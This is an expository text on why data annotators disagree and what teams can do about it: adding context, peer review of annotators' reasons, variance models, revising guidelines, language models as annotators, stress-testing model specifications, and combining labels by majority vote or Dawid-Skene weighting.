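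Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that annotators disagreed more when given more context. They were testing whether annotators disagree because they fill in missing details differently, in which case supplying those details should reduce disagreement. For 300 pairs of related words, they asked people whether one word implied the other, then whether a sentence containing the first implied the same sentence with the second, and finally whether a whole paragraph implied that sentence. The variance of the ratings, on a scale adjusted for how each person used the slider, rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs.

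In one example, people broadly agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, most decided it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group stayed neutral. The paragraph gave them more to interpret, but it was also more work to read, which could have made their ratings less careful. Separate clusters of ratings were no more evident with paragraphs than with sentences, so the extra variance with paragraphs may be mostly noise.

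Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, ran a closer test in which the same five people judged each item with and without the added evidence. The first sentences in SNLI are captions of photographs, so annotators could judge a statement first against the caption and later against the photograph. Of 225 items, disagreement fell on 63 and rose on 85. On average it rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Some of these changes are probably ordinary inconsistency, since Abercrombie and colleagues found that many people change their labels even when the item stays the same. A photograph also shows much that its caption leaves out, but viewers must decide for themselves what is going on.

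The annotators had explained each label and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For the 170 items on which the disagreement changed in amount or kind, Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations. In 157 pairs, the annotator kept the same label but gave a new reason. Confidence averaged about 4.7 on items that split 3 to 2, compared with 5.4 on unanimous ones. People on both sides of a split were often fairly confident, so a team can't rely on annotators to flag the items they find doubtful.

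Adding context is still worth trying. If the five annotators of the website comment keep disagreeing after reading its thread, the team has ruled out the possibility that they disagreed only because they hadn't seen it. This doesn't show that the annotators differ in values, because they may also be interpreting the thread differently.

### Having annotators judge each other's reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used both annotators' reasons and a second look to build VariErr, a dataset for separating annotation errors from human label variation. Three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers labelled 500 inference pairs from the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each label. This produced 1,933 combinations of a label and an explanation.

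At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, without the annotators' names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgements, including some about their own explanations. A label counted as an error only if none of the people who had chosen it judged that their own explanation made sense.

Annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 combinations (88.6 percent). They withdrew contradiction most often (18 percent) and neutral least often (6 percent). Weber-Genzel and colleagues report errors on 188 of the 500 items, but that figure seems to count every item on which any annotator withdrew a combination. By the stricter definition, 129 labels were errors, as the number of distinct labels across all items fell from 878 to 749.

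In one of the pairs, the first sentence says the price of newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says they "can cost as much as $5".

| Label | Chosen by | Explanation, in brief | Who accepted the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Annotator 4 | It is 5 dollars for a piece | Nobody |
| Neutral | Annotators 1 and 3 | The text gives no upper limit on the price | All four, for both explanations |
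| Contradiction | Annotator 2 | The text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | Annotators 3 and 4 |

The entailment label looks like a misreading of cents as dollars, and its author withdrew it. Annotator 2 also withdrew contradiction, so that label is an error too under the project's rule. But two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction, so it would have stayed if the project had gone by the majority of peers. Annotator 2's second judgement seems better, because a lowest price doesn't determine the highest. The two who accepted the explanation may have been thinking of what is plausible in practice, since something that can sell for 5 cents seldom costs $5.

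Krippendorff's alpha for the four annotators was initially 0.35. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers dropped the labels that annotators had withdrawn themselves, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only the labels that a majority of peers accepted. Almost any procedure that removes unpopular labels will raise agreement, so these increases don't show that the remaining labels are right. A more informative result is that items still had an average of 1.5 labels each after annotators had withdrawn their own mistakes.

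VariErr also tests whether counting votes can find errors. Annotators had withdrawn 35 of the 100 VariErr labels with the least support among ChaosNLI's 100 crowdworkers, and 47 of the 100 with the least support from peers who had read the explanations. A random 100 would have included about 15 withdrawn labels. GPT-4, a language model from 2023 that also saw the explanations, did about as well as the peers. Rare labels are therefore more likely to be errors, but deleting the 100 that were rarest among the crowdworkers would have removed 65 that someone still stood by.

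### Whether a withdrawn label was a mistake

Weber-Genzel and colleagues treat a withdrawn label as an error because the annotator who gave it no longer defends it. This is a better standard than a majority vote, but that annotator has also just read the other annotators' reasons. Hiding the names reduces the pressure to go along with a particular colleague, though a persuasive argument can still change the annotator's mind.

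Sometimes the mistake is obvious. Annotator 1 labelled one pair, about Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia, as both contradiction and entailment. The explanation for entailment was that both sentences "suggest that the speaker does not understand". This has nothing to do with Jesuits and probably belonged to a different item. All four annotators, including Annotator 1, rejected the explanation.

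Another pair looks more like a case of persuasion. The first sentence is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility," and the second says that these students will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 1 chose neutral because the text doesn't say whether they will be delighted. Annotator 2 chose entailment because savouring something implies delight. In the second round, Annotator 1 rejected the explanation for neutral and accepted the one for entailment, while Annotators 3 and 4 still found neutral sensible. The dataset kept the neutral label only because Annotator 3 had also chosen it and stood by it. Otherwise neutral would have been recorded as an error, even though the annotators were split two against two.

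An annotator who is persuaded by others can also be correcting an error. In the newspaper example, Annotator 2 may have changed position because they read in the other explanations that the text gave no upper limit. On a factual or rule-based task, someone who notices overlooked evidence has corrected a mistake, even if another person pointed it out. Someone who comes round to another view on an opinion task has changed their mind, and their earlier label is still an accurate record of what they thought at the time.

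Annotators may have had other reasons for withdrawing their own labels. They may have wavered, as people do when they relabel difficult items without reading anything new. Or they may have rejected a badly worded explanation while still believing the label. A project could separate these possibilities by having annotators relabel the item before they see anyone else's reasons, and again afterwards. A label that changes before they see those reasons was a slip or a borderline judgement. A label that changes only afterwards suggests that the reasons influenced the annotator.

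### Dividing disagreement into its sources

With enough labels, a team can also estimate how much each source contributes to disagreement across a whole dataset. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a method that psychologists and survey researchers use for imperfect measurements. For a task with one correct answer per item, they model the tendency of annotator *i* to label item *j* correctly on occasion *t* as a sum:

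tendency = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here μⱼ is the item's true label, βⱼ is the item's difficulty, ρᵢ is the annotator's general tendency and σᵢⱼₜ is momentary noise. A curve converts the sum into a probability. For tasks where people can hold different valid views, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the difference between the annotator's settled interpretation of the item and the shared one.

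For the website's comments, β is the difficulty everybody has with a comment that names no group, and ρ is Ben's tendency to call comments hateful more readily than Anna does. The term σ covers errors like Anna's when she misreads a word because her phone rings, while δ covers the view of an annotator who labels this comment hateful every time because they think any demand for immigrants to leave is hateful.

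Chew and colleagues applied three versions of the model to VariErr. In the first, they counted a label as an error if it differed from the label whose explanations had received the most approval, and in the second, if its own author had withdrawn it. In the third, they analysed every judgement of every explanation to see whether acceptance depended on the item, the author, the judge or the combination of author and judge. The table shows how much each source varied, on a log-odds scale. Figures are comparable within a column.

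| Source of variation | Differing from the consensus label | Withdrawing one's own label | Accepting an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Author of the label | 0.09 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| Judge | – | – | 1.16 |
| Combination of author and judge | – | – | 0.23 |

They conclude that individual truths fit VariErr better than a single shared truth, because disagreement followed stable differences between annotators and between pairs of annotators. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest.

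The second column shows how much annotators varied in their readiness to withdraw their own labels. With a variance of 1.41, a typical annotator withdrew about 7 percent of their labels, while one who was a standard deviation readier to do so withdrew about 21 percent. The higher rate could reflect careless labelling in the first round or just a greater willingness to admit mistakes. It doesn't show that the annotators interpreted the items differently.

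The third column doesn't meet the criterion that Chew and colleagues set in advance. For individual truths, they expected the variances for authors and for author-judge combinations to be far larger than the variance for items. Those two variances were 0.02 and 0.23, while the item variance was 0.94. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the variance between judges, which was 1.16. But a lenient judge and a strict one can give different ratings even if they interpret every sentence the same way. Personality may account for part of such a difference, since Xu and Jurgens cite work that links traits such as agreeableness to lenient ratings.

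The item and judge variances are also too close to rank. The item variance is estimated from 500 items, but the judge variance is estimated from only four people. Even if each judge's strictness were known exactly, a 95 percent interval for the judge variance would run from less than half the estimate to more than ten times it. The low variance for authors is more reassuring, because it suggests that the four differed little in how well they wrote explanations.

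Some of the sources in the model are hard to separate with these data. To distinguish a settled interpretation from momentary noise, the same person must label the same item more than once, but VariErr's annotators labelled each item once and then judged explanations. Chew and colleagues' two "trials" are two definitions of error applied to the same label. They treat the author-judge combinations as a sign of personal interpretation, but in four of the 16 combinations people are judging their own work, so any tendency to favour it would add to the figure.

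Their finding about ambiguous items needs similar care. The odds of differing from the consensus label were about nine times higher for these items than for others. But they called an item ambiguous if annotators had accepted more than one label for it, and at least one annotator will nearly always have chosen a label other than the consensus for such an item.

Chew and colleagues acknowledge that two annotators may regularly agree for several reasons. They may share a shortcut, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common mean the same thing, they may have trained on the same examples, or they may both know something that the others don't. On the website, two annotators who recognise a neo-Nazi code would agree with each other and differ from everyone else every time it appeared, and the team should adopt their label. Two people with unusual values would produce similar statistics,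 but in that case the team should keep both labels.

A more modest reading of the VariErr results is that the items varied in difficulty and the four judges varied in strictness. To find out whether people also had stable interpretations of particular items, a team would need more annotators, each labeling every item at least twice. Twenty people labeling 50 disputed comments twice would supply 2,000 labels. If they explain their labels at the end of the second round, before seeing anyone else's, the team can also find out whether a stable minority is relying on its values, a shortcut or a fact that the majority doesn't know.

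## Revising guidelines that annotators read differently

When annotators' reasons show that they understood a comment the same way but applied different rules to it, the team has to revise its guidelines. This mostly applies to rule-based tasks and to the conventions that factual tasks need. On an opinion task, the team can clarify the question, but prescribing the answer would destroy the information it wanted.

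Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement, as the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues showed, but few teams can write them on the first attempt.

### The revision cycle

Suppose the team with the website has five annotators independently label 100 pilot comments, and they disagree on 24. The team asks the annotators for their reasons and groups the 24 comments by the question the guidelines leave unanswered.

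| What the reasons show | Disputed comments | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators differ on whether quoting a slur to condemn it counts | 9 | Writes a rule |
| Annotators differ on whether a comment that names no group counts | 7 | Writes a rule |
| Nobody can tell from the comment who "they" are | 5 | Shows the thread |
| Someone misread the comment or hit the wrong key | 3 | Corrects the label |

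In the nine comments with quoted slurs, people mostly describe being insulted. Some annotators marked them hateful because the guidelines mention slurs, and others marked them not hateful because the writer isn't attacking anyone. Both readings fit the guidelines, so whoever is responsible for the policy has to choose. If quoting a slur counts as hateful, the filter will remove complaints by the people the slur targets.

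| | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Before | A comment is hateful if it attacks people for their nationality, race or religion, for example with a slur. |
| After | A comment is hateful if it uses a slur against people. If it only quotes a slur, judge the writer's own words. It is not hateful if they condemn the slur or report it as an insult. It is hateful if they endorse the slur or attack the group in another way. If they do none of these, choose "cannot tell". |

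The rule also needs examples, especially ones close to the boundary. Here X stands for a slur:

- "A man on the bus called my mother an X. I'm still shaking." Not hateful.
- "He called them X, and somebody had to say it." Hateful.
- "Don't call them X. Vermin is a better word." Hateful, although the writer objects to the slur.
- "'X', he said." Cannot tell.

Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, had language models write each new rule in the form "if, then, except", which forces the writer to state when the rule does not apply. They addressed the most common kind of mistake first. They also showed the model some items it already labelled correctly and told it not to write anything that would change those labels.

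The team should test the new rule on fresh comments. Annotators who remember discussing the nine comments will agree on them even if the rule doesn't help anyone else, and a rule written to fit those nine may not work on others. Kim and colleagues revised their guidelines using 10 documents and tested them on another 100.

Labels from before the revision may also need redoing. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo rewrote vague definitions for labelling sentences by who might say them, such as a man, a child or a vegetarian. Under the new rules, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as something only a vegetarian would say. On the sentences that annotators relabelled, kappa between the old and new labels for the speaker's gender was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The team had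 picked many of these sentences because a model disagreed with their old labels, so the whole collection probably changed less. Still, mixing the old and new English labels would have combined two definitions of "male".

The cycle then repeats until it stops helping. Kim and colleagues stopped when the model's labels matched the known answers closely enough, or when a revision brought no improvement, and they discarded that revision. A team without known answers has to rely on agreement instead, and does better to stop when clearer wording no longer reduces disagreement than to set a fixed target for agreement. Some tasks will never reach a fixed target, and others will reach it while the guidelines still have an obvious gap.

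It can be hard to tell from small samples whether revised guidelines have reduced disagreement. Suppose the annotators disagree on 24 of the first 100 comments, 13 of the next 100 and 11 of the 100 after that. The margin of error for the first drop is about 11 percentage points, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. The drop from 13 to 11 could easily be due to chance. A more sensitive test is to collect 50 or more new comments that quote slurs, randomly give some annotators the old guidelines and others the new ones, and compare how much the annotators within each group disagree.

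Some disagreement will remain after any revision. To build their benchmark ANT-A, Ke, Wang and colleagues (*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, 2026) had ten professional annotators label about 50 items from each of seven tasks, then answered the annotators' questions and rewrote the guidelines. Five of the annotators then independently labelled each of 1,500 items per task. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting bills into 31 categories but only 0.39 for a two-way judgement about medical privacy. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks. That may be right for some tasks, but the guidelines may also have gaps that one round of questions about 50 items didn't reveal.

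### Fourteen political science codebooks

If unclear guidelines or texts cause a disagreement, competent annotators should disagree on the same items, whether or not they are human. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this on 14 published political science studies. From each study they took one yes-or-no label, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent, and drew 100 texts at random. Most of the codebooks were unpublished, so the researchers reconstructed them from the articles with help from the language model GPT-5.5 and checked the results themselves.

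Thirteen language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, labelled all 1,400 texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all doctoral students, also labelled all the texts themselves from identical codebooks, without training and without discussing difficult cases.

Krippendorff's alpha among the three was 0.87 for attacks on opponents but −0.02 for emotive language in parliament, where an average pair agreed on just over half of the texts. Many parliamentary speeches contain routine thanks and praise for colleagues, and the codebook didn't specify whether those count as emotive. The last two rows of the table give the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 13 models' labels for a text will differ.

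| | Seven tasks on which people agreed more | Seven tasks on which people agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a person, for every model except the oldest | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' labels differ, on texts where the three people agreed | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Models' labels differ, on texts that split the three people | 25.0% | 23.9% |

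The models disagreed roughly three times as often on texts that people also disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a model's disagreement with one person is not by itself evidence that the model is wrong, since another person might well have disagreed too.

They also recruited 165 American crowdworkers and gave each one 20 texts from one task, ten on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The workers also disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, where the chance that two of their labels differed was 38 percent, compared with 24 percent on the others. But on the same 20 texts per task, the workers' alpha with the three researchers averaged 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. The models agreed with the researchers more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks.

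The annotators were the authors, and specialists might have found the texts easier. Five political scientists with doctorates in relevant fields labelled 20 texts each from two of the tasks. They agreed with each other 93 percent of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60 percent on texts where the models were divided. With two labels, 60 percent is not much better than guessing, so expertise did not settle how to label these texts.

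The title's claim that people and models are "observationally equivalent" needs qualifying, as the researchers partly do themselves. Their human benchmark is low because nobody trained the three annotators or ran a pilot, and a trained team would probably agree more. The reconstructed codebooks were also very short, with most definitions and rules limited to ten words. However, in three further studies with detailed codebooks, the models again disagreed more on texts where the three researchers disagreed.

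To see whether clearer instructions would improve agreement, one of the researchers rewrote the codebook for a task with an alpha of 0.27. The texts were advice to American leaders during Cold War crises, and annotators decided whether each was mainly about the adversary's politics or about military matters. When the three researchers relabelled the same 100 texts with the new codebook, alpha rose to 0.64. Several recent models agreed with the researchers at alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than with the old codebook, perhaps because they couldn't follow the longer instructions.

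The rise from 0.27 to 0.64 probably overstates the effect of the new wording, because one of the three annotators had written the new codebook and all three had seen the texts before. The crowdworkers provide a cleaner test because the researchers randomly assigned them to the old or new version. The chance that two workers' labels differed was 42 percent with the old version and 29 percent with the new one. Agreement with the researchers rose only from 60 to 66 percent, which could be due to chance with 22 workers and 20 texts. The new codebook clearly made the workers more consistent, but it is uncertain whether it moved them towards the reading the researchers intended.

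It is also unclear which change helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, but the two versions they print have nearly the same definition and rules and differ mainly in four worked examples. Even in the new version, they warn that texts mixing politics and military matters "may be hard to code" without fully settling how to code them. In a separate experiment, they gave seven models 64 versions of the instructions for each task, with different parts left out. Explicit classification rules raised agreement with people the most, by about 3 percentage points on average, while background on the study and its data made almost no difference.

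### Sending experts to the disputed items

Most items in a random sample are easy, so experts who review such a sample spend much of their time on texts that reveal nothing about the guidelines. If models and people find the same items hard, a team can have several models label thousands of items cheaply and show the experts only the ones the models disagree on. Nakamura and colleagues recommend doing this after people have labelled a small random sample. They also recommend dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may only show that the model is weak.

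The models should come from different developers. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first tried giving models the personas of individual experts, but the labels hardly varied. Running one model repeatedly is also an unreliable substitute. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests, GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once in ten runs on 41 percent of the texts that people labeled differently and 11 percent of the rest, but Qwen2.5-7B did so on only about 2 percent of each group.

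He and colleagues compared three workflows for using experts' time after disagreements among models have identified the disputed items. Two education specialists had spent six months developing a codebook with 29 labels for what tutors do in mathematics lessons. The researchers went back to the earliest version and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 tutor utterances.

In Codebook Verifying, a language model rewrote the rules, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited its changes. In Question Answering, a model looked for patterns in the disputed utterances and wrote questions based on those patterns, such as how to tell one label from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and the model revised the codebook from their answers. In Rationale Labeling, the experts labelled disputed utterances without seeing the models' labels and explained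 each choice. The model then turned their labels and reasons into rules.

The researchers tested every codebook by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other utterances that the experts had already labelled.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Codebook Verifying, two versions | 53 minutes | 52.0% and 53.7% |
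| Question Answering, four versions | 179 minutes | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Rationale Labeling | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months of part-time work | 57.8% |

Codebook Verifying produced almost no improvement. A model drafting a rule for a borderline case has no information about which side the experts would choose, so its rule is a guess, though it may look reasonable to someone skimming the draft. In Rationale Labeling, experts decide actual cases before anyone writes a rule. Most of the improvement came from the labels on which the models had disagreed most, where F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels) rose from 0.30 to 0.57.

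This doesn't mean that three hours can replace six months, because the two experts had finished the long process before they tried the workflows and brought what they had learned to them. They also did Rationale Labeling last, after the other workflows. The comparison is also unfair to their final codebook, because the experts did not update settled labels when they changed the rules, so some labels in the answer key may follow older rules. Accuracy here measures how well models apply a codebook, and a version that suits models might be tiresome for people to use. With one project and two experts, the safest conclusion is that experts should judge disputed cases and give reasons rather than edit a model's draft.

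### Rules for the behaviour of AI models

AI companies face a similar problem with the constitutions or model specifications that describe how their models should behave. During training, language models judge answers against such a document, much as annotators apply guidelines. If a rule is unclear or contradicts another, the models being trained receive inconsistent signals and may learn different behaviour.

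Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used disagreement between models to search for such rules. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. The researchers produced more than 410,000 requests and analysed a varied subset of about 300,000.

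Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The measure of disagreement was the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value's 12 scores. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

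Models from different companies may disagree because their makers want different things. The researchers therefore also tested five OpenAI models trained on the same specification, which was then the only detailed one available to the public. They took 1,000 requests from each of three pools and had three models from different companies check every answer against the full specification. An answer failed if most of the checkers rated it a violation or ambiguous.

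| Requests | At least one of the five models fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much five OpenAI models disagreed, the share on which all five failed to comply with the rules rose from 0.7 percent at the low end to 9.7 percent at the high end. High-disagreement requests on which all five fail are the most informative, because at least one of five very different answers should usually comply if the rules are consistent. When none does, the rules may contradict each other so that no answer can satisfy them. The researchers found such contradictions when they read examples. If very different answers all comply, the rules have another weakness, because they give no guidance on which answer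 is better.

The method is better for finding passages to rewrite than for estimating how many there are. The numbers depend heavily on the checkers, which had the same trouble with the document as the models under test. Each pair of checkers agreed about 70 percent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.42. If one checker's objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five models would have failed on 49.4 percent of the high-disagreement requests instead of 9.7 percent. Some failures may also come from faults the five models share rather than from the rules. And because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts, the percentages don't show how often the rules fail in ordinary use.

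After rewriting a passage, the company needs to know whether the new draft is clearer. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing both drafts on the same concrete cases with the same raters. Each rater says whether the rule permits the case and whether it prohibits it. The response counts as 1 if the rater says the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if the rater says it prohibits the case and doesn't permit it, and 0.5 otherwise, because the rater is undecided. If *m* is the average over all raters, the rule's ambiguity for that case is 4*m*(1 − *m*). The rule's overall score is the average ambiguity over all cases.

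Suppose five raters consider the comment about the man on the bus. Under the old guidelines, three say it is allowed and two say it isn't, so *m* is 0.6 and the ambiguity is 0.96. If all five allow it under the new rule, the ambiguity is 0. If all five were undecided, the ambiguity would be 1, the maximum, even though an ordinary agreement measure would score their identical answers as full agreement.

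Dong and colleagues found that a language model asked to rate ambiguity directly missed rules that sounded decisive but divided raters, while testing the rules on cases exposed the problem. They automated this test by having models invent the cases and act as raters. The automated results agreed substantially with human results, but the researchers compared the two only on university speech policies.

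Unclear guidelines can be supplemented with conventions for interpreting them, as well as rewritten. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) borrows both approaches from American law, where legislators and agencies clarify rules and courts follow conventions for interpreting unclear ones. Early results suggest that each approach can make models' judgements more consistent. A company may even want to leave some room for interpretation because, as Dong and colleagues point out, vague laws can be adapted to technology that lawmakers didn't foresee. But annotators who apply a vague rule separately will each adapt it in their own way, so someone still has to decide the new cases.

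### How revision goes wrong

The surest way to make annotators agree is to give them a rule that needs no judgement, but such a rule can produce wrong labels. Suppose the website team published a list of slurs and told its annotators to mark a comment as hateful only if it contains one. The annotators would agree almost perfectly, but they would mark the comment about the man on the bus as hateful and "These people should all go back where they came from" as not hateful.

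Reliability and validity can conflict. Nakamura and colleagues point out that counting keywords is easy to repeat but usually misses part of the concept, while a broader judgement captures more of it but depends more on the reader. The rule about quoted slurs should improve both reliability and validity, because the old guidelines had left out something that mattered to the policy's purpose. The conflict begins when the remaining disputes are about judgements that the concept itself requires, such as whether a joke is contemptuous. From then on, a team can increase agreement only by measuring something simpler.

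Duolingo's general definitions show how easily this happens. A sentence counts as "adult" if it involves drinking alcohol or caffeine, and as "meat-eater" if the speaker eats eggs. Annotators can apply these rules quickly, and the rules may suit a company labeling sentences for its own product. But a researcher who used them to study age or diet would count teenagers who drink cola as adults and many vegetarians as meat-eaters. After each revision, someone who knows what the labels are for should read a sample of the items whose labels changed.

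Teams also create false agreement by making annotators choose a label for unclear items. If the guidelines say "when in doubt, choose 'not hateful'", annotators will agree about comments that none of them can interpret. In Duolingo's dataset, every sentence received a yes or a no for each attribute. If a sentence was still unclear after a senior expert's review, the first annotator's label stood. Gao and colleagues kept these borderline sentences, so a yes based on clear evidence looks the same as one person's guess. A "cannot tell" label would have preserved the difference, though annotators may overuse it to avoid hard decisions.

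Annotators may also agree because of coaching that was never written into the guidelines, as Krippendorff warned. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025) argues that written guidelines are incomplete if annotators also need training. Unlike trained annotators, a language model has only the text. The researchers gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the guidelines that people had used to mark disease names in a collection of medical abstracts. Its F1 was 0.36 with a brief instruction and 0.46 with the full guidelines. It rose to 0.50 after a model revised the guidelines in light of the mistakes, and to 0.58 after a human expert did so. GPT-4o often skipped "tumor", which the project counted as a disease because the medical vocabulary it followed lists the word as a synonym for cancer.

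One way to check whether guidelines are complete is to give them to new people who have had no training. If the new people agree with each other much less than the experienced annotators do, the experienced annotators are following some rules that aren't written down. This check is better than looking at a model's mistakes, which can't prove that the guidelines are incomplete because a weak model may fail to follow a clear rule.

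Finally, a team that looks only at disagreements will miss what everyone gets wrong. On the 20 texts from the specialists' two tasks that divided the models least, the models agreed with each other 98.6 percent of the time but with the specialists only 89.5 percent. Some of that gap comes from the specialists' own inconsistency, since they agreed with each other on 93 percent. But a team that sent experts only the disputed texts would have missed the rest. In He and colleagues' project, even the labels that divided the models least had an F1 of only 0.66 with the earliest codebook and 0.73 with the best revision.

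Models trained on much the same text are likely to miss the same things, just as Anna and Ben both missed the neo-Nazi code. Each round of review should therefore include some randomly chosen comments on which every annotator and model agreed.

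## Settling on one answer when the labels conflict

Annotators will disagree about some comments no matter how often the website team revises its guidelines, and some uses of the labels require a single answer. The filter has to either remove a comment or leave it up, and a test that counts right and wrong answers needs an answer key. Teams usually get a single answer by majority vote, by giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, or by adjudication.

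| Method | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Annotators are about equally reliable, are right more often than wrong, and make their mistakes independently |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | Each item has one correct label, and annotators' labels on other items show how far to trust them |
| Adjudication | Discussion, or a better-qualified reader, gets closer to the correct label than the original annotators did |

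### Majority vote

On factual and rule-based tasks, majority vote corrects occasional mistakes by individual annotators, but it works badly when only a few annotators have the relevant knowledge. If only two of five annotators recognise a neo-Nazi code, the other three outvote them on every comment that contains it.

Votes can also tie. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares ways to combine labels from two annotators, and under its majority rule a tie becomes "uncertain", one of three possible labels. A team whose only labels are "hateful" and "not hateful" needs another way to break ties.

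On an opinion task, a majority vote just decides whose view the filter will follow. This may be fair for a single comment. But if the same 40 percent of users lose every vote on comments about immigration, the filter never follows their view on that subject.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

The team could give more weight to the annotators who are right more often, but to identify them it would need the correct labels, which it is still trying to find. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way around this problem in 1979, and Xu and Jurgens trace many later methods back to it.

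Dawid and Skene's model describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person chooses each label when a given label is correct. With two labels, the table comes down to the share of hateful comments that the annotator catches and the share of harmless ones that they wrongly mark as hateful. A computer then estimates the labels and the tables together:

1. It gives every comment a provisional probability of being hateful, such as the share of annotators who marked it hateful.
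2. Taking these probabilities at face value, it calculates how common hateful comments are and how often each annotator makes each kind of error.
3. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability for every comment.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, or EM. It searches for the error rates that would make the labels people actually gave most probable.

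To see how step 3 works, suppose that 30 percent of comments are hateful. Annotator A is right 90 percent of the time, on hateful and harmless comments alike, and B and C are right 60 percent of the time. A marks a comment hateful, while B and C mark it not hateful. The odds that a random comment is hateful are 0.3 to 0.7. A's label is nine times as likely if the comment is hateful as if it isn't (0.9/0.1). B's and C's labels are each two-thirds as likely (0.4/0.6). Multiplying these gives

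odds = (0.3 / 0.7) × 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 1.71

which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 63 percent. The model therefore chooses "hateful", against the majority. It would side with B and C if A were right less than 84 percent of the time.

When the computer returns to step 2, this comment counts as 0.63 of a hateful comment and 0.37 of a harmless one. It adds 0.63 of a missed hateful comment to both B's record and C's, and 0.37 of a false alarm to A's.

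The multiplication is valid only if annotators make their mistakes independently. If B and C learned the same wrong rule from the same trainer, their two labels are one piece of evidence, and the probability should be 72 percent. The model also gives an annotator the same error rates for all hateful comments, although sarcasm is harder to spot than a slur. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) uses such a table to simulate dermatologists, and acknowledges that the simulation ignores differences between clear and unclear images of the same disease.

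The estimates also require enough labels from each annotator. Xu and Jurgens note that such models can perform poorly when labels are sparse, as they often are in crowdsourced data. A team can make the estimates more reliable by including comments whose correct labels it already knows.

In practice, weighting may change little. For *Concordance in basal cell carcinoma diagnosis* (2024), four dermatologists looked for signs of a common skin cancer in 204 images, and one differed clearly from the others on about half. Majority vote and EM still produced the same or nearly the same labels for 200 images.

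Doctors face a similar problem when several of them outline the same tumour or organ on a scan. The usual weighting method, STAPLE, estimates how much of the true area each doctor includes and how much of the background each leaves out (*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation*, 2022). But most of a scan is background that nobody would include. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (He, 2026) found that this pushed STAPLE towards accepting any point that about 32 percent of the outlines included, without really estimating who was reliable. The paper recommends majority voting for panels of up to ten.

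### When the same people keep disagreeing

Because Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has a correct label, it must treat every disagreement as somebody's error. Suppose five annotators give their opinions on 100 comments. All five call 20 hateful and 60 not hateful. The other 20 comments demand that immigrants leave the country. Three annotators call all of these hateful, and two call them all harsh political opinions. The computer starts from the shares of votes and then repeats its two steps.

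| | Probability that the disputed comments are hateful | Hateful comments that the two annotators seem to miss |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 38% |
| After one round | 98% | 49% |
| After two rounds | Over 99.99% | 50% |

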